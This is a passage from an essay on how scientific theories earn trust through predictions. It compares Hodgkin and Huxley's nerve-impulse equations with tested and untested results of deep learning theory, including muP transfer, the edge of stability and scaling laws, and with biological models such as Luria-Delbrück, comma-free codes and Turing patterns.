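θ = √(Ka / 2RC)

Here a is the axon's radius, R is the resistance of the fluid inside it, and K is a constant that depends only on the membrane. The calculation gave K = 10.47 per millisecond. For an axon with a radius of 0.238 millimetres, a resistance of 35.4 ohm centimetres and a capacity of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, the formula gives 18.8 metres per second. They measured 21.2 metres per second in that axon, so the prediction was about 11% too low.

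| Quantity | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at 18.5 °C (metres per second) | 18.8 | 21.2 |
| Threshold for firing at 6 °C (mV) | About 6 | About 8 |
| Peak conductance (millisiemens per square centimetre) | 31 to 53 | About 40 |
| Apparent inductance of the resting membrane at 25 °C (henries) | 0.39 | 0.2 |

The speed is the most famous of these results, but by itself it is weak evidence, because the mistaken carrier theory had produced 18.4 metres per second. The two calculations differ in where their numbers came from. In 1947 Hodgkin and Huxley assumed convenient values and could change them between runs. In 1952 they made no adjustment to fit the impulse, and remarked that doing so would have been extremely hard, because nobody could usually tell in advance how changing an equation would alter the solution.

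The equations also reproduced behaviour that seems unrelated to speed. A second shock soon after an impulse has no effect, and a slightly later one produces a smaller impulse. A squid axon often fires when an experimenter switches off a current that has been making its inside more negative, and the calculated axon did too. The equations imply that a current rising slowly enough will never make the axon fire. Rashevsky's two-factor theory had implied the same, but Hodgkin and Huxley could name the ions responsible.

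Several details of the calculated impulse were wrong, including a peak that was too sharp and too few sodium ions crossing the membrane in both directions. Hodgkin and Huxley attributed these two errors largely to their use of the fourth power of n. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay in the potassium current better, but they had judged the improvement not worth the trouble. They could check this explanation within the model, because an impulse that follows the end of an inhibiting current starts with an unusually low n, which delays the potassium current further. The calculated peak of such an impulse was rounder, and more sodium crossed the membrane.

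The equations also overestimated the exchange of potassium between the inside and outside of the axon, and Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that they had no satisfactory explanation for this. They said the equations should apply to short-term responses of an isolated squid giant axon. The equations omit the further process that a living axon needs to restore its sodium and potassium, and other tissues would need different constants even if the equations had the same form.

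### From carriers to channels

The clamp experiments refuted the carrier theory that had inspired them. If negatively charged carriers moved inward to deliver sodium, their movement would itself be an outward electric current. This current could go undetected only if the carriers were few and fast. But the sodium current took an appreciable time to reach its peak, which required more carriers or slower ones. A large outward current should therefore have preceded the sodium current, and the records showed no sign of one.

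After giving up one attractive mechanism, Hodgkin and Huxley were careful about the next. They wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they tentatively had in mind. Equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the impulse equally well.

The potassium result that Hodgkin and Huxley could not explain was a better clue than the results their equations predicted correctly. They had calculated the exchange by assuming that each ion crosses the membrane independently of the others. In 1955 Hodgkin and Richard Keynes used radioactive potassium to show that potassium ions interfere with one another, as they would if they moved in single file through a long, narrow pore. Brown counts this finding as a prediction of ion channels. Moving in single file makes it harder for an ion to go against the overall flow, which may partly explain why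 the 1952 calculation gave too much exchange.

Many biophysicists remained wary of channels. At meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to say first that it implied nothing about mechanism. In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Carl Craver quotes this account from Bertil Hille, one of the main advocates of channels.

Direct evidence came from recordings of the current through individual channels. Huxley cites Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann's first such recordings, from frog muscle in 1976, and recordings from single sodium channels in rat muscle cells in 1980. In 1984 another group worked out the protein sequence of the electric eel's sodium channel from its gene. *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* recounts that Roderick MacKinnon and colleagues crystallised a potassium channel in 1998.

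These discoveries confirmed only some of the 1952 guesses. In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, Levy notes that a potassium channel has four subunits that change shape as it opens, which fits the fourth power surprisingly well. But the subunits do not cross the membrane, unlike the particles Hodgkin and Huxley imagined. Some channels inactivate when a ball-shaped part of the protein blocks the mouth, much as the two had imagined.

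### Whether the equations explain the impulse

Craver argues that the equations do not explain the nerve impulse. He compares them to Ptolemy's model of the planets, which predicted where planets would appear in the sky without showing why they move. The equations describe how conductance changes with voltage but not what changes it, and on this view scientists could explain the impulse only after they had discovered how channels work. In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* (2008), he adds that deriving the impulse partly from laws of physics does not explain it.

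Craver's reason is practical, since someone who knows a mechanism can say when a regularity will break down. For example, tetrodotoxin stops impulses by blocking sodium channels. Setting gNa to zero in the equations reproduces the effect, but no one could have predicted from the equations that such a poison might exist.

Levy replies that Hodgkin and Huxley left out molecular detail on purpose. Their model needs only many independent gates, each open or closed, whose small contributions add up to a smooth current. If 100 gates are each open half the time, the number open typically varies by 5, or 10% of the average. With a million gates, the variation is 0.1%. Researchers confirmed this picture in 1980 by adding up several hundred recordings of single sodium channels, which switched on and off at random. The total resembled the current of a whole cell. They did not need to know a channel's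 structure. Levy compares the approach to population genetics, which tracks how common an allele is without describing each animal's life.

Hodgkin and Huxley's words support both Levy and Craver. Just after the warning that Craver relies on, they describe voltage-dependent changes in permeability as "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" they had calculated. Levy seems right that their account explains the impulse at the level of the whole axon, but Craver is right that it does not explain the changes in permeability.

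How safely the equations can be extrapolated depends on which part of them the new case uses. A thicker axon changes only the radius a, and the effect follows from the physics of electrical cables. A voltage step much larger than 110 mV depends on the fitted rate formulas, which nobody had checked at such voltages. The better-founded terms also need testing, since VK changed less with the external potassium concentration than physical chemistry required.

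New kinds of cell can require new terms. In 1971 John Connor and Charles Stevens described neurons from molluscs related to snails by keeping the form of the equations and adding another potassium current, based on measurements of its behaviour. Claude Meunier and Idan Segev later pointed out that the original model describes the sodium channel's timing incorrectly and cannot reproduce the randomness that comes from individual channels. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* questions whether a purely electrical model can fully account for the impulse.

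### How far this was theory-first

Hodgkin and Huxley went through a theory-first phase. Huxley says that their calculations of 1946 to 1948 certainly helped them interpret the clamp records, because they had already seen what a delayed potassium current and a self-limiting sodium current could do. But the same calculations also made a false mechanism look plausible. In 1949 they published another convincing calculated impulse, this time with constants matched to their first clamp records and no inactivation. Experiments that year showed that inactivation does occur.

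Hodgkin and Huxley built most of their lasting theory from measurements. They took the circuit from physics but found its conductances by experiment. Their 1952 work is therefore a good precedent for a programme that uses early theory to decide what to measure, but a poor one for a programme that hopes to derive its results before doing experiments.

A useful check on a theory is to ask which experiment supplied the value of each free parameter, and whether the theory claims to predict that same experiment. Hodgkin and Huxley could answer both questions for nearly every number they used. A research programme is in trouble if its members must refit the parameters for each new result and still count the agreement as a success.

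## Which predictions of deep learning theory have been tested

Experiments have confirmed some predictions of deep learning theory, but theorists have also explained many results that were already known, which is a weaker test of a theory. Theorists correctly predicted hyperparameter transfer and a geometric pattern inside transformers. Researchers discovered the edge of stability and scaling laws by experiment, and theorists explained them afterwards, at least in part. Two older theories, one about why networks generalise and one about how they train, did badly in tests.

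### Tuning a large model on a small one

Trying dozens of learning rates on a very large model takes too much compute, so engineers would like to tune a small model and copy its settings. With the usual scaling, however, the best learning rate depends on the model's width. In one image-classification test, it changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192.

A simple linear network shows why. Its output is (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ)x, where x is a single number and each u starts with a size of about 1. A gradient step changes each v by θu, where θ depends on the data but not on the width n. This changes the output by θ(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)x, or about θnx, so the change is 32 times as large at a width of 8,192 as at a width of 256. Dividing the learning rate for the v's by n removes this dependence on width.

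The rich limit gives a rule of this kind for every layer, and together these rules are called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested whether μP lets engineers copy hyperparameters from a small model to a large one. In a translation experiment, they compared tuning the full model of 40 million parameters directly with tuning a version of 4 million parameters and copying its settings. The same computing budget allowed 5 trials on the full model or 64 on the small one. They repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with copied settings and 35.00 with direct tuning. When they copied settings without μP, training diverged.

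They also tuned a model of about 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of the language model GPT-3. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model's loss on held-out text was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. This comparison is less clean than the translation experiment because the two models also differed in numerical precision and, by mistake, in part of their design.

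Some settings did not transfer from the small model to the larger one. The best amount of regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its data, depends on the sizes of both the model and the dataset. The best scale for the starting weights changed with the network's depth. Transfer also required the small model to meet a minimum size, such as a width of about 256.

Many developers of language models have since used versions of μP, but the original explanation of why it works has held up less well. The theory describes the limit of infinite width and does not predict how quickly the best learning rate converges as width grows. The method is useful only if the learning rate converges while the loss is still improving with width, since otherwise a model wide enough for tuning would already perform as well as the large one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou,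 2025) gave the first proof that the best learning rate converges to a fixed value, but only for linear networks.

The theory also assumes that each update to a layer's weights lines up closely with the layer's inputs, so that the same percentage change in the weights has a larger effect in a wider layer. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested this assumption in language models and found that it held only briefly at the start of training. After that, a given percentage change had about the same effect at every width, so μP made the updates in wide layers too small. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, could gradually cancel this reduction. Transfer worked well with a form of weight decay that did so, but was poor in longer runs with the standard form. They could reproduce much of μP's benefit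 by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites research in which transfer worked mainly early in training unless engineers adjusted the weight decay.

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) compared μP with a standard scaling that differed from it in four ways. They tested all 16 combinations of these differences on models with up to about a billion parameters. Most of μP's advantage came from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. Raising that one rate made the standard scaling about as good as μP. They ran each configuration only once, but the finding agrees with a warning from Yang, Hu and colleagues in 2022 that lowering the learning rate everywhere would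 leave the embeddings of a wide model almost untrained.

The two findings are compatible because Kalra and Barkeshli used one rule to scale the hidden layers' learning rate throughout, while Kosson and colleagues studied that scaling. Together, the findings suggest that engineers need only part of μP, and partly for reasons the theory did not give. Hodgkin and Huxley's carrier theory had a similar fault, since it gave nearly the right speed for the nerve impulse but assumed the wrong mechanism.

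### A shape predicted inside transformers

Computational mechanics is a theory of what an ideal observer has to remember in order to predict a sequence. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses one of two coins. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and after each toss the person has a 20% chance of switching coins. An observer who sees only the results starts with even odds on which coin is in use. After one head, the chance that the next toss will use the heads-prone coin is 74%. A second head raises this to 78%, while a tail instead lowers it to 34%.

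With two hidden possibilities, the observer's belief is a point on a line, and with three it is a point in a triangle. For some processes, the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, asked whether a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, would contain this pattern after learning to predict such a process. They calculated the fractal from the process, trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol, and looked for a linear map from its internal activity to the triangle. The fractal appeared and became clearer during training. For another process, in which different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones, they found the pattern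 by combining activity from several layers.

This is a good test because the shape is complicated and the researchers calculated it without using the network, although fitting the linear map to the network's activity gave them some freedom. A more serious limit is that they built the process themselves and so knew its hidden states. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so nobody can yet calculate the corresponding shape for a large language model.

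### The edge of stability

If the loss in one direction is ½Sx², where S is its curvature, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. When S is greater than 2/η, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. The toy network with the loss (θ − 3)² diverged at a learning rate of 1.1 because its curvature, 2, is greater than 2/1.1, or about 1.82.

In a large network, sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the most steeply curved direction. Traditional theory implied that sharpness must stay below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, for training to succeed. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and other researchers reported that it usually does not. When they trained networks on the whole dataset at each step, sharpness rose to about 2/η and hovered there, while the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell in the long run. They called this the edge of stability.

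*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a learning rate of 0.01, in which sharpness reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction, as the traditional theory predicts, but the swings also reduced the sharpness. A swing of size x adds a term ½x²∇S to the gradient, where ∇S points in the direction in which sharpness increases fastest. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so larger swings push the network towards flatter regions, where the swings die down.

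Following every swing is difficult, so Cohen and colleagues averaged over them. When the weights swing in only one direction, the average path follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where w stands for the weights and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Cohen and colleagues found σ² by assuming that sharpness stays at 2/η, as it does in experiments. The swings must then reduce sharpness exactly as fast as ordinary descent increases it, which gives

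σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L) / |∇S|²

If ∇S · ∇L is −50 and |∇S|² is 10,000, for example, σ² is 0.01 and a typical swing is 0.1.

Cohen and colleagues predicted the size of the swings and the path of the weights. They took the sharpness plateau at 2/η from earlier observations, so it does not count as a prediction. The formula matched the measured swings, and the calculated path stayed close to the real one for thousands of steps, while a calculation that ignored the swings drifted away. A more general version handles swings in several directions at once, and the method also works for RMSProp, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. The derivation is informal and does not explain why sharpness rises.

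The theory covers training on the whole dataset, but engineers train language models on random batches, usually with the optimiser Adam. Adam has a higher sharpness threshold because it carries some of each step over into the next. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the threshold as (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where η is the learning rate and β₁ sets how much carries over. If β₁ is 0.9, the threshold is 38/η. The sharpness compared with this threshold must account for how Adam rescales each parameter. With random batches, the threshold also depends on noise. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) describes a regime in which reducing the batch size alone can make the quadratic approximation diverge.

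Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the effect at more than 3,000 points in over 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each point they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected it for directions that curve downwards, and simulated training at a range of learning rates. In one case the simulation was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at a rate 20% higher, which means that training was near the edge of stability.

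The tested language models often trained at the edge of stability, but not always. Training moved away from the edge when the learning rate became small enough, as it usually does late in a run, and when batches were below a certain size. At a very high learning rate of 0.04, training went well past the edge. The estimated stability threshold was only about a tenth of the learning rate, and the final loss was worse. These results clarify when the edge of stability occurs in language models, but much larger models remain untested.

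### Scaling laws

The loss of a language model usually falls in a regular way as the amount of training text increases:

L = L∞ + A/P^α

Researchers train models on increasing amounts of text and fit the formula L = L∞ + AP^(−α) to the loss L by choosing L∞, A and α. Here P is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. On logarithmic scales, the excess loss L − L∞ then falls along a straight line with slope −α. If α is 0.185, ten times as much text reduces the excess loss by 35%, and halving the excess loss takes 42 times as much text.

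Similar laws hold for model size and computing power. Engineers use them to predict a model's loss before training it, and to divide a budget between a larger model and more data. A common rule is 20 training tokens per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters.

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used for decades before Newton explained them. Theorists have suggested that the scaling exponents come from the geometry of the data, from power laws in the task, or from the way networks pack many features into limited space, and the architecture and optimiser may matter too. No theory can yet predict the exponents reliably across realistic settings.

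Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives the general form of the law from the statistics of words, but leaves the values of the exponents to a fuller theory. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, go further and predict α for two collections of text. Their argument has three steps:

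1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as 1/n^β. In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about 1/√P. A model can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).

2. Longer context makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining excess uncertainty falls roughly as 1/n^γ.

3. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, the limit on that reach determines the loss. Putting the first two steps together gives α = γ/(2β).

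| Text | β | γ | Predicted α |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by AI) | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The predictions agreed well with the measured curves. For TinyStories, the confidence interval for the measured exponent overlapped the predicted range when Cagnetta and colleagues fitted no more than the first 10 of 12 points. For WikiText, the two overlapped when they fitted all 8 points. The WikiText prediction is not very precise, however. Halving the excess loss takes about 65 times as much text if the exponent is 0.166, but almost 400 times as much if it is 0.116.

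Cagnetta and colleagues describe their theory as having no free parameters, but β and γ are free parameters in the sense used here because they have to be measured. They measured β fully independently, by counting tokens in the text. They estimated γ from how the loss of trained language models falls as the context gets longer. This is only partly independent, because the theory is then used to predict how the loss of similar models falls with more data. It helps that several quite different kinds of model gave about the same γ. The experiments covered useful context of only a few dozen tokens, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time.

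Even a perfect prediction of the loss would not be enough to predict what a model can do. Yang, Hu and colleagues used μP to tune a version of GPT-3, which had a lower loss than the comparison model. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the tuned model did better when neither model saw examples first (73.5% correct against 70.8%) but worse when both saw several (74.7% against 77.1%). Abilities can also change much faster than the loss. If a task takes ten correct steps in a row, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 95% raises the success rate from 11% to 60%.

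### Two theories that failed their tests

Classical learning theory gives upper bounds on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. In many of its results, the bound depends on how many different functions the network could represent. A rough version adds √(d/n) to the training error, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of examples. For a network with 1.6 million parameters and 50,000 training images, this allows an error of more than 500%. Since no network can have an error above 100%, the bound is true but useless for predicting how well this one will do.

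Better mathematics could not have fixed generalization bounds that depend only on a network's architecture, the number of training examples and the training error. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. It learned all the training labels and classified about 86% of new images correctly. When they trained it again with random labels, it still learned every label but got about 90% of new images wrong, which is no better than chance. Such a bound has to give the same limit in both cases, so it must allow an error of at least 90% even for the network that was wrong only 14% of the time.

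Later bounds also depend on the data and the trained network. Average-case predictions of the error have done better than the classical bounds. Simon and colleagues report that, for lazy networks, these predictions are accurate when they include the structure of the data.

The information-bottleneck theory of training lasted a much shorter time. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) described two phases of training, in which a network first fits its training labels and its hidden layers then slowly discard information about the input that isn't needed to predict the labels. They attributed this compression to the randomness of training and argued that it helps networks generalise.

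Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that the compression depended mainly on the type of unit in the network. The original experiments used units whose output levels off near 1 and −1, and estimated information by sorting the outputs into bins. If such a unit has a weight of 0.5, inputs of 1, 2 and 3 give outputs of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.91, which fall into different bins when each bin is 0.1 wide. With a weight of 3, the outputs are all above 0.99 and share a bin, so information seems to have disappeared. ReLU units, which are more common in modern networks, do not level off for large inputs, and networks that used them usually showed no compression phase. Some networks generalised well without compressing. Compression also appeared in training without random batches, although the randomness of the batches had been proposed as its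 cause.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the critics had estimated the information badly, and that ReLU networks also compress when the estimates are better. The objection was reasonable, because the estimates are very sensitive to the method, but it also applies to the original evidence. If a network gives every input a slightly different output, the exact output retains all the information about the input, so the measured compression depends on the size of the bins or on how much noise the researcher adds.

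Researchers have since studied how a network's internal representations cluster, which is easier to measure. Simon and colleagues describe a pattern called neural collapse, in which the representations of each class gather tightly around their average late in training. The averages spread out as evenly as possible. With ten classes, the directions from the centre to any two averages are about 96 degrees apart. Theorists have explained this arrangement for training with a common type of loss and a little weight decay.

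### How the inputs were measured

Hodgkin and Huxley measured their parameters in one experiment and predicted the outcome of another. The best results in deep learning come fairly close to this standard.

| Result | Inputs | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter transfer | Scaling rules from theory, settings tuned on a small model | Good settings for a much larger model |
| Belief-state geometry | A known process, and a linear map fitted to the network | The pattern inside the network |
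| Edge of stability | The observed plateau, and gradients calculated from the network | The size of the swings and the path of training |
| Scaling exponents | β counted in the text, γ estimated from trained models | How fast the loss falls with more data |

Hyperparameter transfer resembles Hodgkin and Huxley's theory of nerve impulses. Their formula describes how an impulse's speed depends on the axon's radius, and the membrane's properties set the scale. Similarly, μP specifies how learning rates should depend on width, and tuning a small model sets the scale. The large model isn't used for tuning, so measurements on it test the prediction independently.

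The theory of central flows passes a more detailed test, because the average path it predicts at the edge of stability has to match a long series of weights without being fitted to them. But calculating this path requires the gradients of the loss and the sharpness at every point along it, so the theory is better at explaining a training run than at forecasting one without the network and its data. Hodgkin and Huxley, by contrast, could calculate a nerve impulse from a fixed set of equations without taking new measurements as it developed.

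None of the four results predicts a large network's performance from measurements made before any network has been trained. Such a prediction would be closer to calculating the speed of a nerve impulse from the properties of a membrane.

A funder can ask a research group which numbers it predicted before the experiment and which of those predictions were wrong. A group with no failures to report may have made only safe predictions. It is a worse sign if the group responds to every failed test by changing how it measures the predicted quantity.

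## Other biological theories as a check on the pattern

The five questions separate Rashevsky's work from population genetics and from Hodgkin and Huxley's work, but that proves little, because anyone who knows how three stories ended can find questions that fit them. A better check is to try the questions on other theories, here about resistant bacteria, the genetic code, patterns in embryos, and predators and prey. Only the first four questions apply, since none of these theories was offered as a way to prevent a harm.

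### Luria and Delbrück's jackpots

A virus that attacks bacteria can clear a cloudy culture within hours. The culture often turns cloudy again later, because a few bacteria survive and their descendants are resistant. In the early 1940s biologists disagreed about whether contact with the virus made a few bacteria resistant or merely killed those that had not already become resistant by mutation. Testing the survivors' descendants could not settle the matter, because both sides expected them to be resistant.

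Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, worked out how the number of bacteria that survive a virus should vary between separate cultures. If each bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, independently of the others, the number of survivors follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean.

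If the bacteria mutate while the culture is growing, the number of survivors depends heavily on when they mutate. A bacterium that mutates just before the virus is added counts as one survivor, but one that mutated ten divisions earlier has left 1,024. Most cultures should therefore contain few resistant bacteria, and an occasional culture should contain a huge number. Luria and Delbrück calculated that the ratio of variance to mean should be roughly M/ln M, where M is the total number of mutations in all the cultures.

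| Source of the samples | Mean | Variance | Variance ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One culture, sampled 10 times | 16.7 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 9 separate cultures | 26.8 | 1,217 | 45 |
| 87 separate cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 | 225 |

The repeated samples from one culture were a control, and they showed that the counting method added no extra variation. Of the 87 separate cultures, 29 contained no resistant bacteria and four contained more than 200. If the survivors had been a random sample with a mean of 28.6, the chance of finding a particular culture empty would have been less than one in a trillion.

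The mutation theory was not very accurate. For the 87 cultures, M was about 495, so the theory predicted a ratio of 80, but the observed ratio was 225. Two methods of estimating the mutation rate from the same experiment also gave results that differed by a factor of five. Luria and Delbrück attributed both problems to an excess of early mutations, perhaps because actively growing bacteria mutate more often. But the rival theory predicted a ratio of 1, so this error hardly mattered. A rough theory can settle a question if its competitor predicts something very different.

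The theory also changed what counted as a good experiment. Luria and Delbrück had first tried to measure the proportion of resistant bacteria accurately, but the results seemed impossible to reproduce from day to day. They realised that the mutation hypothesis predicted this variation. Luria later recalled getting the idea in February 1943, while watching a colleague play a slot machine at a dance, and the journal received the paper in May.

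The result does not cover every kind of resistance. Some bacteria can acquire immunity to a virus through a system called CRISPR, which Explore Biology's *mutations relentless drivers of evolution and disease* describes as Lamarckian evolution.

### The comma-free code

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Genes specify the order of the amino acids with a sequence of four kinds of base. Pairs of bases give 16 combinations, which is too few, and triplets give 64, which seems too many. Also, nothing in the sequence of bases marks where one triplet ends and the next begins.

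Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956), in *Comma-less Codes*, a note that they developed into a journal article the following year, offered one solution to both problems. They supposed that only some triplets make sense, and that any triplet straddling two of these is nonsense. A cell could then find the right reading without commas. The largest possible number of sense triplets follows from a short argument:

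1. A triplet of one repeated base, such as AAA, cannot make sense. Two in a row would give AAAAAA, which a cell could also read from the second or third letter. Removing the four triplets of this kind leaves 60.

2. The other 60 form groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, in which each triplet is a rotation of the others. If ACG makes sense, then ACGACG is a possible message. It contains CGA and GAC in the wrong positions, so both must be nonsense. At most one triplet in each group can make sense, which leaves (64 − 4)/3 = 20.

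3. A code with all 20 does exist. Number the bases from 1 to 4, and accept a triplet only if its second number is larger than the first and at least as large as the third. Exactly 20 triplets qualify. In the message 121 143, for example, the misplaced triplets are 211 and 114, and both break the rule.

Crick's colleague Sydney Brenner recalled that "20 became the magic number" (Goldstein, 2018, *On Francis Crick, the genetic code, and a clever kid*). Theorists assumed that any scheme that produced it had to have some merit. But everyone knew the number beforehand, and other rules produced it too. If the order of the bases in a triplet makes no difference, there are 4 combinations with all three bases alike, 12 with two alike and 4 with none alike, or 20 in all. When many clever people are looking for a scheme that produces a known number, finding one is weak evidence that the scheme is right.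 Crick admitted in 1958 that he could not tell whether the idea was nonsense or the heart of the matter.

The theory did make one prediction that could easily fail, that the four repeated triplets code for no amino acid. Nirenberg and Matthaei contradicted it in *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli* (1961). They added artificial RNA made entirely of the base uracil (U) to an extract of broken bacteria, and measured how much radioactive phenylalanine, an amino acid, ended up in protein. The reading rose from 44 counts per minute per milligram of protein to 39,800. None of the other RNA preparations in that test raised it above 60. UUU, one of the four repeated triplets, therefore stands for phenylalanine.

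Crick rejected comma-free codes in his Nobel lecture, published as *On the Genetic Code* (Crick, 1963), because of such results and his own group's genetic experiments. In those experiments, one or two extra bases disabled a gene, but a suitable set of three restored some of its activity. This suggested that cells read the message in threes from a fixed starting point. The 1956 note had mentioned that possibility but set it aside because there was no evidence for or against it, which is the kind of choice Rashevsky's critics had complained about.

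The mathematician Solomon Golomb, who had worked on the genetic code, later described the approach of those years as asking "How would Nature have done it, if she were as clever as I?" *Ode to the Code* (Hayes, 2004) quotes the remark and explains that the real code seems to favour tolerance of errors over efficiency. Several triplets often specify the same amino acid, so a small copying mistake may do no harm.

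### Turing's patterns

In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing asked how an almost uniform ball of cells could develop a pattern. He proposed that two substances could produce one by reacting with each other and diffusing. He called the model "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification", as Ball (2015) recounts in *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology*.

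In the best-known version, one substance, the activator, promotes its own production and that of a second, the inhibitor. A chance rise in the activator makes it rise further and also produces more inhibitor. The inhibitor diffuses faster than the activator, so too little stays behind to flatten the peak, and what spreads outward stops other peaks from forming nearby. Farther away, the inhibitor's effect fades and a new peak can grow.

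A small example shows why the difference in speed matters. Let u and v be the amounts by which the activator and inhibitor differ from their uniform levels, and suppose that

∂u/∂t = u − 2v + ∇²u

∂v/∂t = 2u − 3v + D∇²v

The ∇² terms describe diffusion, which lowers peaks and fills troughs, and D is the ratio of the inhibitor's diffusion rate to the activator's. If D is 1, every small disturbance dies away. If D is 20, ripples between about 7 and 25 units long grow, while longer and shorter ones still die away. In a full model, further terms eventually stop the growth. The tissue therefore develops stripes or spots with a characteristic spacing, although nothing marked their positions in advance.

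Few biologists noticed Turing's paper for twenty years. Hans Meinhardt and Alfred Gierer worked out the activator–inhibitor version in 1972 without knowing about it, and modellers went on to imitate the patterns on zebras, leopards and seashells. These pictures were persuasive but did little to test the theory, because nobody could identify the substances or measure their rates. Lewis Wolpert had also proposed a rival theory, in which a substance spreads from one side of a tissue and each cell responds to the concentration it meets. Grafting experiments on chick wings, published in 1968, seemed to show that digits form this way.

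Experiments on the fruit fly in the 1980s and early 1990s then seemed to settle the matter against Turing. Certain genes in the fly's embryo switch on in seven evenly spaced stripes, and the experiments showed that a Turing mechanism does not produce them, although modellers had thought it did. *Patterning with clocks and genetic cascades*, a review from 2021, explains that separate stretches of DNA control individual stripes or pairs of stripes. Each stretch responds to the mixture of proteins at a particular position in the embryo, and that mixture goes back to proteins the mother placed in the egg. Green and Sharpe, in *Positional information and reaction-diffusion* (2015), write that this discovery almost killed off Turing's idea.

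Support came later, from other systems:

- In 1990 chemists in Bordeaux produced the first Turing pattern in a real chemical reaction, a band of stationary spots in a strip of gel.
- In 2006 researchers proposed that proteins called Wnt and Dkk act as activator and inhibitor in spacing the hair follicles of mice. Mutant mice with too much Dkk developed patterns that matched the model.
- In 2012 another group identified a likely pair of proteins behind the ridges on the roof of a mouse's mouth.
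- In 2014 experiments and computer models gave strong evidence for a Turing mechanism in the digits of the mouse, which theorists had first proposed in 1979. Drugs that suppressed the relevant proteins changed the number or spacing of the digits as predicted.

The evidence from flies refuted only a claim about flies, but many biologists had taken it to refute the mechanism in general. Even so, the revival has limits. In zebrafish skin, the pigment cells seem to activate and inhibit each other directly rather than through diffusing chemicals, so they fit Turing's general scheme better than his chemistry. *Hierarchical patterning modes orchestrate hair follicle morphogenesis* (2017) describes a class of competing models in which cells gather into regular clumps by moving, sticking together or pulling on their surroundings. A regular pattern alone therefore cannot show which process made it.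 The argument about flies isn't completely settled either, since Pacific Standard's *Eye on the Fly* reports that James Sharpe suspects Turing's mechanism plays a larger part in their stripes than most of the field believes.

### Predators and prey

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently proposed the same equations for predators and prey in the 1920s. Lotka came to them partly through chemistry. As Ball explains, he had described an oscillating reaction in 1910 as an analogy for animals eating one another. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then

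dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

Here a is the growth rate of the prey without predators, and d is the death rate of the predators without prey. The xy terms represent encounters between the two. More prey lead to more predators, which reduce the prey. The predators then starve until the prey recover, so both populations cycle. Over a full cycle, the prey population averages d/c and the predator population averages a/b.

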